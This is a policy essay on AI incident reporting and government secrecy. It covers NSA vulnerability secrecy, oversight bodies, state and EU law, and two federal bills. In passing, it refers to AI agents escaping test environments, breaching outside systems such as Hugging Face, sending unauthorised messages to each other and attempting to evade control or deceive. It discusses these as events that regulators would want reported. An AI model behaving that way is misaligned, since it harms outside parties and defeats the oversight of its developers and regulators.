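EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, is the standard example of what can go wrong. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. In May 2017, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

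Critics object that the NSA runs the secretariat of the process despite having a larger stake in it than almost anyone. The process is also a presidential policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress. The charter lets agreements with private or foreign partners restrict disclosure. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

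Outsiders can see very little of the results. Congress requires an unclassified count of the flaws that the government discloses each year. The count for 2023 was 39, including ten that the government had kept secret after earlier reviews. The government did not report how many flaws it was still keeping secret, so readers could not work out what share it discloses.

The process suits the December findings poorly because it assumes that an agency holds knowledge of a flaw and a manufacturer can repair it. Here the companies held that knowledge, and no single manufacturer is responsible for a mathematical problem. The companies' statement describes consultation with the government but does not mention the process. A comparable procedure for dangerous discoveries by AI would at least give civilian departments a vote and require someone to review each decision to keep a discovery secret. However,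 a yearly review might be too slow because models improve within months.

### The testing framework that only participants can read

The government has also kept unclassified rules private, including the voluntary framework for early access to powerful models, which agencies had finished by early August. Executive Order 14409 does not classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

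The White House's AI framework should set the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure when the government receives a model. Only companies taking part in the process will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Outsiders did not know which "trusted partners" would receive models early, or whether those partners could include foreign governments.

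Publishing the White House's tests in full might help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. That is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but a weaker one to hide who may see a company's model or how long a review takes. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports puzzlement at the decision not to release the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer cannot plan for rules it does not know, while its largest competitors helped to write them. The libertarian Cato Institute also objected to the secrecy in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026).

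Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that members of Congress had also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News. In December, VandeHei wrote that the administration was still keeping its heavier scrutiny of models out of public view, for reasons that were not entirely clear.

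### Who can make the agencies answer

Four kinds of federal body can examine what the security agencies keep secret, but none has a duty to tell an AI regulator what it finds.

| Body | What it can demand | Main limit | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Information on all intelligence activities, with subpoenas and budgets as leverage | Members must keep most of it secret | Testing standards for public models in classified settings |
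| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records; documents from outsiders by subpoena | Senior officials can stop some inquiries; the president can dismiss the inspectors | A 2020 Pentagon audit of security for military AI |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Federal agencies' records, through a court if necessary | It cannot sue for records on designated foreign intelligence activities | Reports on the Pentagon's AI inventory and purchasing |
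| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records on counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | It lost its quorum in January 2025 | A report on facial recognition at airports |

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest access. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, though for the most sensitive covert actions he can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. The committees could question the NSA about every model it has held back and write the answers into new law. But they can't ask about something unless they know it happened, and Patel doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge technical material. Both parties also strongly agree that the US must beat China in AI, so members have little reason to criticise the agencies.

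Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can read files that Congress has never heard of. The Pentagon's 2020 audit found that military bodies and contractors had not consistently protected the data and technology in their AI projects, a failing that an outsider could hardly discover. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, and their successors know that he could dismiss them too. The Director of National Intelligence can also block an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital security interests, if he explains his reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. The current director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the White House task force on AI, so he could in principle block an inquiry into work that he leads.

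The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, is the most useful oversight body for outsiders because it publishes most of its reports. It found in 2022 that the Pentagon's process for listing its AI projects needed improvement, and in 2023 that the Pentagon lacked guidance on buying AI. It has done much less work on the intelligence agencies, which can restrict its access to their most sensitive work.

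The oversight board comes closest to the one Deeks has in mind, because it is independent, sits within the executive branch and can see classified records. Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving one. Patel says the board would need a much wider mission and more resources to oversee national security AI as a whole. Its current mission covers counterterrorism and civil liberties, so it probably could not examine whether the NSA was right to keep an encryption weakness secret.

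#### Employees with clearances

An employee who learns something alarming from classified work has far fewer ways to report it than one who sees only company secrets. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector does not pass it on, the employee can go directly to the committees, provided they follow instructions for doing so securely.

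An engineer at an AI company could use this route if the company's work made the engineer a contractor to an intelligence agency. But an urgent concern must involve a serious problem in an intelligence activity, such as a breach of law, and the statute excludes differences of opinion on public policy. That exclusion may cover an engineer who simply thinks the NSA is wrong to hide a weakness. The engineer would have a stronger case if the agency had lied to Congress about the weakness.

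The law prohibits retaliation, but an employee generally has to seek a remedy inside the government and, unlike a Californian employee, cannot sue. Telling the AI Office or a newspaper would be dangerous. Under a separate criminal law, disclosing classified information about codes and ciphers carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison.

### Moving information to civilian regulators

#### Regulators with clearances

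The simplest solution is to give some regulators security clearances. The US government already clears state officials for work such as counterterrorism, and Cal OES runs a centre that handles threat intelligence. A few Cal OES AI staff could receive briefings on the models that concern the NSA. This would be harder for the European Commission, but the EU and the US have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007.

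A security clearance lets a regulator learn secret information but not act on it openly. A cleared official could not cite the NSA's result in a public report or in a fine, which the company has a right to contest. Even an unusually precise question to a developer might reveal the secret. The official could still use the briefing to decide which company to examine first, but the NSA would choose what the briefing included, so the regulator would still depend on the NSA's judgement.

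#### Unclassified summaries

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court provides an encouraging example. It approves surveillance in secret, but since 2015 the law has required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release. Patel argues that even redacted opinions have let the public judge whether some programmes obey the law. She infers that agencies can release more about their use of AI than they usually admit. An October 2024 memorandum from President Biden required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel proposes publishing unclassified summaries of those lists.

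The NSA could similarly publish how many commercial models it had reviewed, how many companies it had asked to delay or change a release, and whether the concern was hacking, cryptography or something else. An adversary would learn little from these figures, but the AI Office would learn that there was something to ask about. It could then send a formal request to the developers, whose own records the US government may not have classified.

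A company might reply that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the US government. It would then face a European fine if it withheld the information, or a dispute with the US government if it supplied it. In California, the federal agreement could override SB 53. A published framework could prevent much of this conflict by stating that nondisclosure terms do not cover what a company must tell other regulators.

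#### Deadlines for declassification

Obama's order already requires officials to set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years, and they can choose up to 25. Either is far too long for AI policy, because a test result from 2026 will be mainly of historical interest by 2036. Long secrecy can also achieve little. British intelligence mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure online shopping, in the early 1970s. Academics in the United States reinvented it within a few years, but the British government did not acknowledge its own discovery until 1997.

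For many AI secrets, it would be better to tie release to an event than to a date. The government could release the results of a safety test when the model goes on sale, and the details of an encryption weakness when critical systems no longer depend on that encryption. The choice of event could change the release date by years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, while Britain's highest-priority systems have more than three years longer.

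An agency hiding something embarrassing will want to postpone any deadline, so someone outside the agency should have to approve the extension. The US has an interagency panel that hears appeals over classification and has often released documents that agencies wanted to keep secret. But most of its members come from departments that classify information themselves, and its cases can take years. To be useful for AI, the panel would need technical staff, a civilian regulator among its members and a time limit of weeks.

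## How do early choices limit what regulators can learn later?

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. The political scientist Paul Pierson illustrated it in a 2000 article with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises to two in three, and after three reds in a row it is four in five. The mix of colours eventually settles at a ratio that depends largely on the first few draws.

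Pierson took several of his mechanisms from the economics of technology. A new institution has set-up costs, which discourage people from replacing it. People learn how to work with it. They also coordinate around it, as railways do around a track gauge, so each new user gives others more reason to join. In politics, the groups that benefit from an arrangement organise to defend it.

Once Cal OES has built a portal and developers have trained staff to decide which events to report, changing the definition of a reportable event creates work for all of them. The original definition also limits the evidence on whether the law works, because the reports are part of that evidence. If a law leaves out near misses, officials receive no reports of them, and the lack of reports looks like evidence of safety. The Hugging Face breach exposed the gap in California's law only because the victim and then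 OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly.

### An executive order that lasted 15 months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president survey industries important to national defence. Companies using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their size and location.

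In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making this a quarterly routine. A company would have notified the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

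The proposal covered planned training, so it would have applied to models that a company never meant to release. It did not require incident reports and would not by itself have revealed the Hugging Face breach. But an official with a list of unreleased models and their test results would have known which companies to question and what to ask them about.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never made the rule final. The Defense Production Act still permits such surveys but does not require them. A statute requiring the reports would have stayed in force until both chambers of Congress voted to repeal it. Trump could still have left the office understaffed or declined to enforce the duty, but a company that ignored it would have risked enforcement by the next administration.

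Cybersecurity offers a close comparison. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 under an executive order to investigate major hacks. The board published a well-regarded inquiry into a breach of Microsoft's email systems. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo, halfway through an investigation of Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which was established by statute and has lasted about 60 years.

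CAISI is closer to the cyber board because Congress has not formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. The reporting process the White House task force is designing would also rest on presidential instructions unless Congress acts.

One part of Biden's order, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, survived. California, New York and Illinois all use it, and so does the leading federal bill.

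### How one state's definition became three states' gap

Three states adopted versions of the same definition of a critical safety incident before anyone could see how it worked in practice. California's, which came first, leaves out most events that hurt nobody, partly because legislators narrowed it to satisfy opponents. New York adopted nearly the same definition in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed a third version on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced its breach.

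Companies had encouraged this kind of copying. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, describing it as "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws that then become a national standard. Rebecca Kern, a technology policy journalist, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so she expects less industry resistance to a federal law modelled on them.

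Matching definitions let a developer write one procedure for all three states and let officials compare what they receive. But a legislature that wants to add near misses now has to adopt a definition that differs from the other states'. Companies can object that the change creates a patchwork, even if they would have accepted the same wording at the start.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published a federal alternative, a set of voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A control near miss falls short of a control incident but creates a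 reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can report both to the three agencies.

Unlike the state laws, the guidance also distinguishes control incidents from cyberattacks. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that breaks into a website by itself has caused a control incident, but if it did so because an attacker hid commands in its input, it has suffered a cyberattack. The distinction is useful for finding the cause, but investigators may need weeks to tell which it was, and a company should not wait that long to report.

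All of this is voluntary. It may be most useful to a regulator as a draft, because a legislature that wants to cover near misses can now copy the published wording.

### A product law for models that may never be products

The EU made a different early choice, about when a company's duties begin. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed EU product-safety law, in which the main duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such rules during negotiations, but they kept the product framework and applied the new duties to providers that put models on the market.

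Applying safety rules only once a product is sold makes sense for a toaster, because a prototype that catches fire in the manufacturer's laboratory doesn't endanger shoppers. But an AI agent can break into someone else's computers before the company has sold anything. This difference gave rise to the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing.

A law's scope is harder to change than a definition. EU lawmakers reopened the AI Act in 2026 and left the wording about the market in place. Moving the starting point to the beginning of training, as California did, would mean rewriting terms used throughout the Act. Opponents could also question whether the treaty allows this change, because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market.

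California's rules cover a model from the start of training but require few incident reports. The EU requires more kinds of report but has weaker authority over models that a company hasn't released. If an unreleased model escapes and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it under either set of rules.

### The agency that receives the reports

Legislators often choose an agency because it already exists and has roughly the right staff. The agency then brings its own habits to the job. The table lists the habits I expect from four types of agency, based on their legal powers and their other work.

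| Host | Likely to collect | Likely to share |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body (CAISI, within NIST) | Test results and whatever companies volunteer | Technical guidance, and evaluations when officials allow it |
| Emergency office (Cal OES) | Short reports of serious events | Warnings within government; yearly totals for the public |
| Market regulator (New York's Department of Financial Services, the EU's AI Office) | Continuing records of how a company behaves, and more on demand | Enforcement decisions, but little of the evidence |
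| Intelligence-led task force (Super Intelligence Force) | Hacks, breaches, jailbreaks and foreign threats | Details for officials with clearances; little for states or other countries |

A standards body needs companies to trust it and has little practice in asking unwelcome questions. An emergency office is good at responding to sudden events but less used to tracking slow changes, such as a model doing more of a company's research each month. New York's financial regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, so its officials know how companies delay reporting, but they know less about training models.

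The body that hosts a reporting system can also influence what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers harm to people's safety and rights but leaves out attacks on AI systems by outsiders. A body led by the Director of National Intelligence would probably prioritize those attacks. If it became the only federal recipient of incident reports, there might be no federal body that accepts reports of discrimination.

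#### The Atomic Energy Commission

The best-documented warning about hosts comes from nuclear power. A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the mid-1960s, researchers updated an earlier estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could do. Reactors had grown larger, and the new estimate was much worse. The commission decided not to publish it, and the public saw the working papers only in 1973. Public hearings that began in 1972 also revealed that some of the government's experts doubted that reactors' emergency cooling would work.

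Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. The Atomic Energy Commission had held both roles for 20 years, during which utilities ordered most of the reactors that the US would ever build.

Even after such a split, an independent regulator needs people whose job is to read reports of near misses and warn other operators. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody was hurt. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made the same mistake 18 months later and lost much of the reactor's core. The new commission set up an office to study operating data from all plants only after that accident.

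Several bodies that might receive AI reports have a similar conflict. The Commerce Department, which would receive the reports under both federal bills discussed below, promotes American exports. The task force's job includes ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in Trump's words as quoted by CBS News. The intelligence agencies use frontier models themselves. Each has a reason to prefer that bad news not become public, though this doesn't prove that any of them would hide it.

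#### The 120-day deadline

The task force's report to Trump is due in mid-February 2027. Hindustan Times says the subjects include AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation.

By then, the New York and Illinois laws will have been in force for about six weeks, and a new Congress will have been in session for about as long. If the reporting system that Emil Michael is designing is already working, legislators will be tempted to write it into law as it stands, because its staff will be trained and companies will know how to use it. Doing so could save a year or more of preparation, but it could also make permanent a design that suited an intelligence-led task force and made little provision for informing states or the public.

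### Two federal bills and the states

Two bills in the House of Representatives would give the federal government a legal right to incident reports. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act has five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

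The table compares two U.S. House of Representatives bills as introduced, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers of models that Commerce designates, mainly by capability | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations |
| **Deadline** | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or continuing danger | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if life is in imminent danger |
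| **Events without harm** | Attempts to evade control, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, some deception |
| **Power to investigate** | Subpoenas, sworn testimony, company records | No subpoenas; extra assessments of the largest developers |
| **Using a report against the company** | Barred, except to enforce the act itself | No such bar |
| **Maximum penalty for not reporting** | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
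| **State laws** | No clause overriding them | Overrides state duties in three areas |

Moran's bill has the stronger tools for learning what happened. Its near-miss clause covers only events averted by luck, such as a third party's intervention, and not those stopped by the developer's own safeguards. But under another clause, an attempt to get round safeguards or enter a system without permission is reportable unless it came solely from a test designed to provoke it and does not suggest similar behaviour in normal use.

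Commerce would also need to know what models can do before it could decide which are dangerous enough to cover. Regulators face the same circular problem with internal models, though CAISI's tests would help Commerce with it.

In return for candour, neither federal nor state officials could use a report to regulate or prosecute the company that filed it. They could still act on evidence from other sources. Developers would still have to file the reports that states already require.

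A bill can improve on a definition it copies, as the FRONTIER Act does. It keeps California's four categories but drops the injury requirement for two of them, stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. But the bill does not define the term, so a developer could argue that it regained control quickly enough for the category not to apply. The post recommends settling this in the bill's text.

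The same post criticizes the bill for giving the office that receives the reports no power to investigate. This slightly overstates the problem, because Commerce could order a new outside assessment of a very large developer after an incident. A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and the post estimates that about five companies meet both thresholds. For incidents at other developers, officials would learn only the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, unless they wrote rules requiring more.

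The bill also lets Commerce raise the computing threshold but never lower it. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer would need only 1/27 as much, so a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²⁴ and fall outside the law. Officials would see this coming, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

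#### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would be unaffected.

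In return, any state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations, so states with no AI law would learn more than they do now. Generally applicable laws would also remain in force, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which rests on such laws, could probably continue.

A federal ban on state rules would limit what regulators can learn later, because states have been the ones experimenting. New York, for example, set a shorter deadline than California's, and Illinois added audits. If a national rule missed a new kind of incident, the gap would exist in every state, and only Congress could fix it. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the ban isn't tied to the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, for example as compelled speech, the ban could remain with nothing to replace the state laws.

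Supporters of a single standard worry about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a December panel that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair point about rules for ordinary AI products, but it carries less weight for frontier reporting, which applies to a few very well-funded companies whose duties in three states are nearly identical.

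On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are "more protective". A state law might have a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, and courts could take years to decide whether it remains in force.

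#### The bills' prospects

In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Moran's bill had become law by 5 December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

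Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56–44. Kern suggests they may prefer to push for stronger safeguards rather than accept a bargain struck in the old Congress. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. The voluntary arrangements may therefore last much longer than intended.

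### Can legislators repair an early rule?

Path dependence makes change difficult but not impossible, and there is already some evidence of change. OpenAI, which had opposed California's attempt at AI safety legislation in 2024, called for the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

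The proposal would close only part of the gap. As quoted, it would require monitoring but does not mention reporting, and it concerns harm to outsiders. It would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but perhaps not the unauthorised messages between agents that OpenAI's staff saw in May. LawAI's proposed amendments would probably cover those messages too. Still, OpenAI's request for a stricter law weakens the argument that the existing wording is a settled bargain. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make that request, since it is already under scrutiny and a new duty would bind its competitors too.

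SB 53 also has the California Department of Technology review the law each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The review should help with the computing threshold, but it covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "critical safety incident", which failed its first test, has no scheduled review. The department also stopped taking public comments for this year's report on 1 June, weeks before the breach.

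A sunset clause is a stronger remedy, because it makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have ended the federal transparency duties and the freeze on state laws after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so its ban on state rules would last until Congress repealed it.

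A sunset clause can also end a useful law by accident. A 2015 law that shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 1 October 2025, as a government shutdown began. Until Congress temporarily revived it in November, companies had to decide whether sharing was still safe. An AI reporting law could lapse in the same way, leaving regulators with a gap in their records that would be hard to fill. It would be safer to let the ban on state laws expire while the duty to report continues.

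### Learning first, or learning instead

The argument for starting with disclosure is that it leaves more options open. A licensing system creates a large agency, licensed companies with a reason to keep others out, and standards that may soon be wrong. A reporting duty is easier to change, and regulators can use what they learn from it to write a better rule. Hoefer makes a version of this argument, saying that a body of reports would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Insurers, courts and standards bodies could also use the reports.

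Suppose there is a 70% chance that frontier models pose a danger serious enough to justify licensing. Licensing now brings a net benefit of $8 billion if the danger is real, and costs $10 billion if it is not, because the system is hard to remove. Licensing now is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10, or $2.6 billion on average. If the government instead spends $0.1 billion on a year of reporting and licenses only if the danger proves real, the delay cuts the benefit to $6 billion. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.1, or $4.1 billion on average, so it is better to learn first.

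That assumes that the reports reveal the danger and that legislators respond. If the chance of both is *q*, waiting is worth 4.2*q* − 0.1, which beats acting now only when *q* is above about 64%. If the reports have an 80% chance of revealing the danger and legislators then have an 80% chance of acting, *q* is 64% and waiting has roughly no advantage. A reporting law that leaves out near misses makes the reports less likely to reveal the danger.

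The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers like disclosure rules because the rules cost the state little and offend few people, and that such rules can crowd out better ones. Some experimental evidence from climate policy supports the claim about crowding out. In a 2019 study, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve.

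Early disclosure rules can also build support for stricter laws. A 1986 law made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. The first national figures, published in 1989, were far higher than many people had expected, and they helped build support for the strict limits on toxic air pollution that Congress passed in 1990. Those figures were public, but California's AI incident reports are confidential, so voters will not see most of the evidence that might persuade them that disclosure alone is not enough.

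AI law so far fits neither account neatly. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Illinois then added an audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company uses it only internally. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed going further, with government testing of high-risk systems before release and federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Disclosure laws have not stopped legislators from proposing stronger rules, but the Illinois audit requirement is the only such rule American legislators have passed for frontier models.
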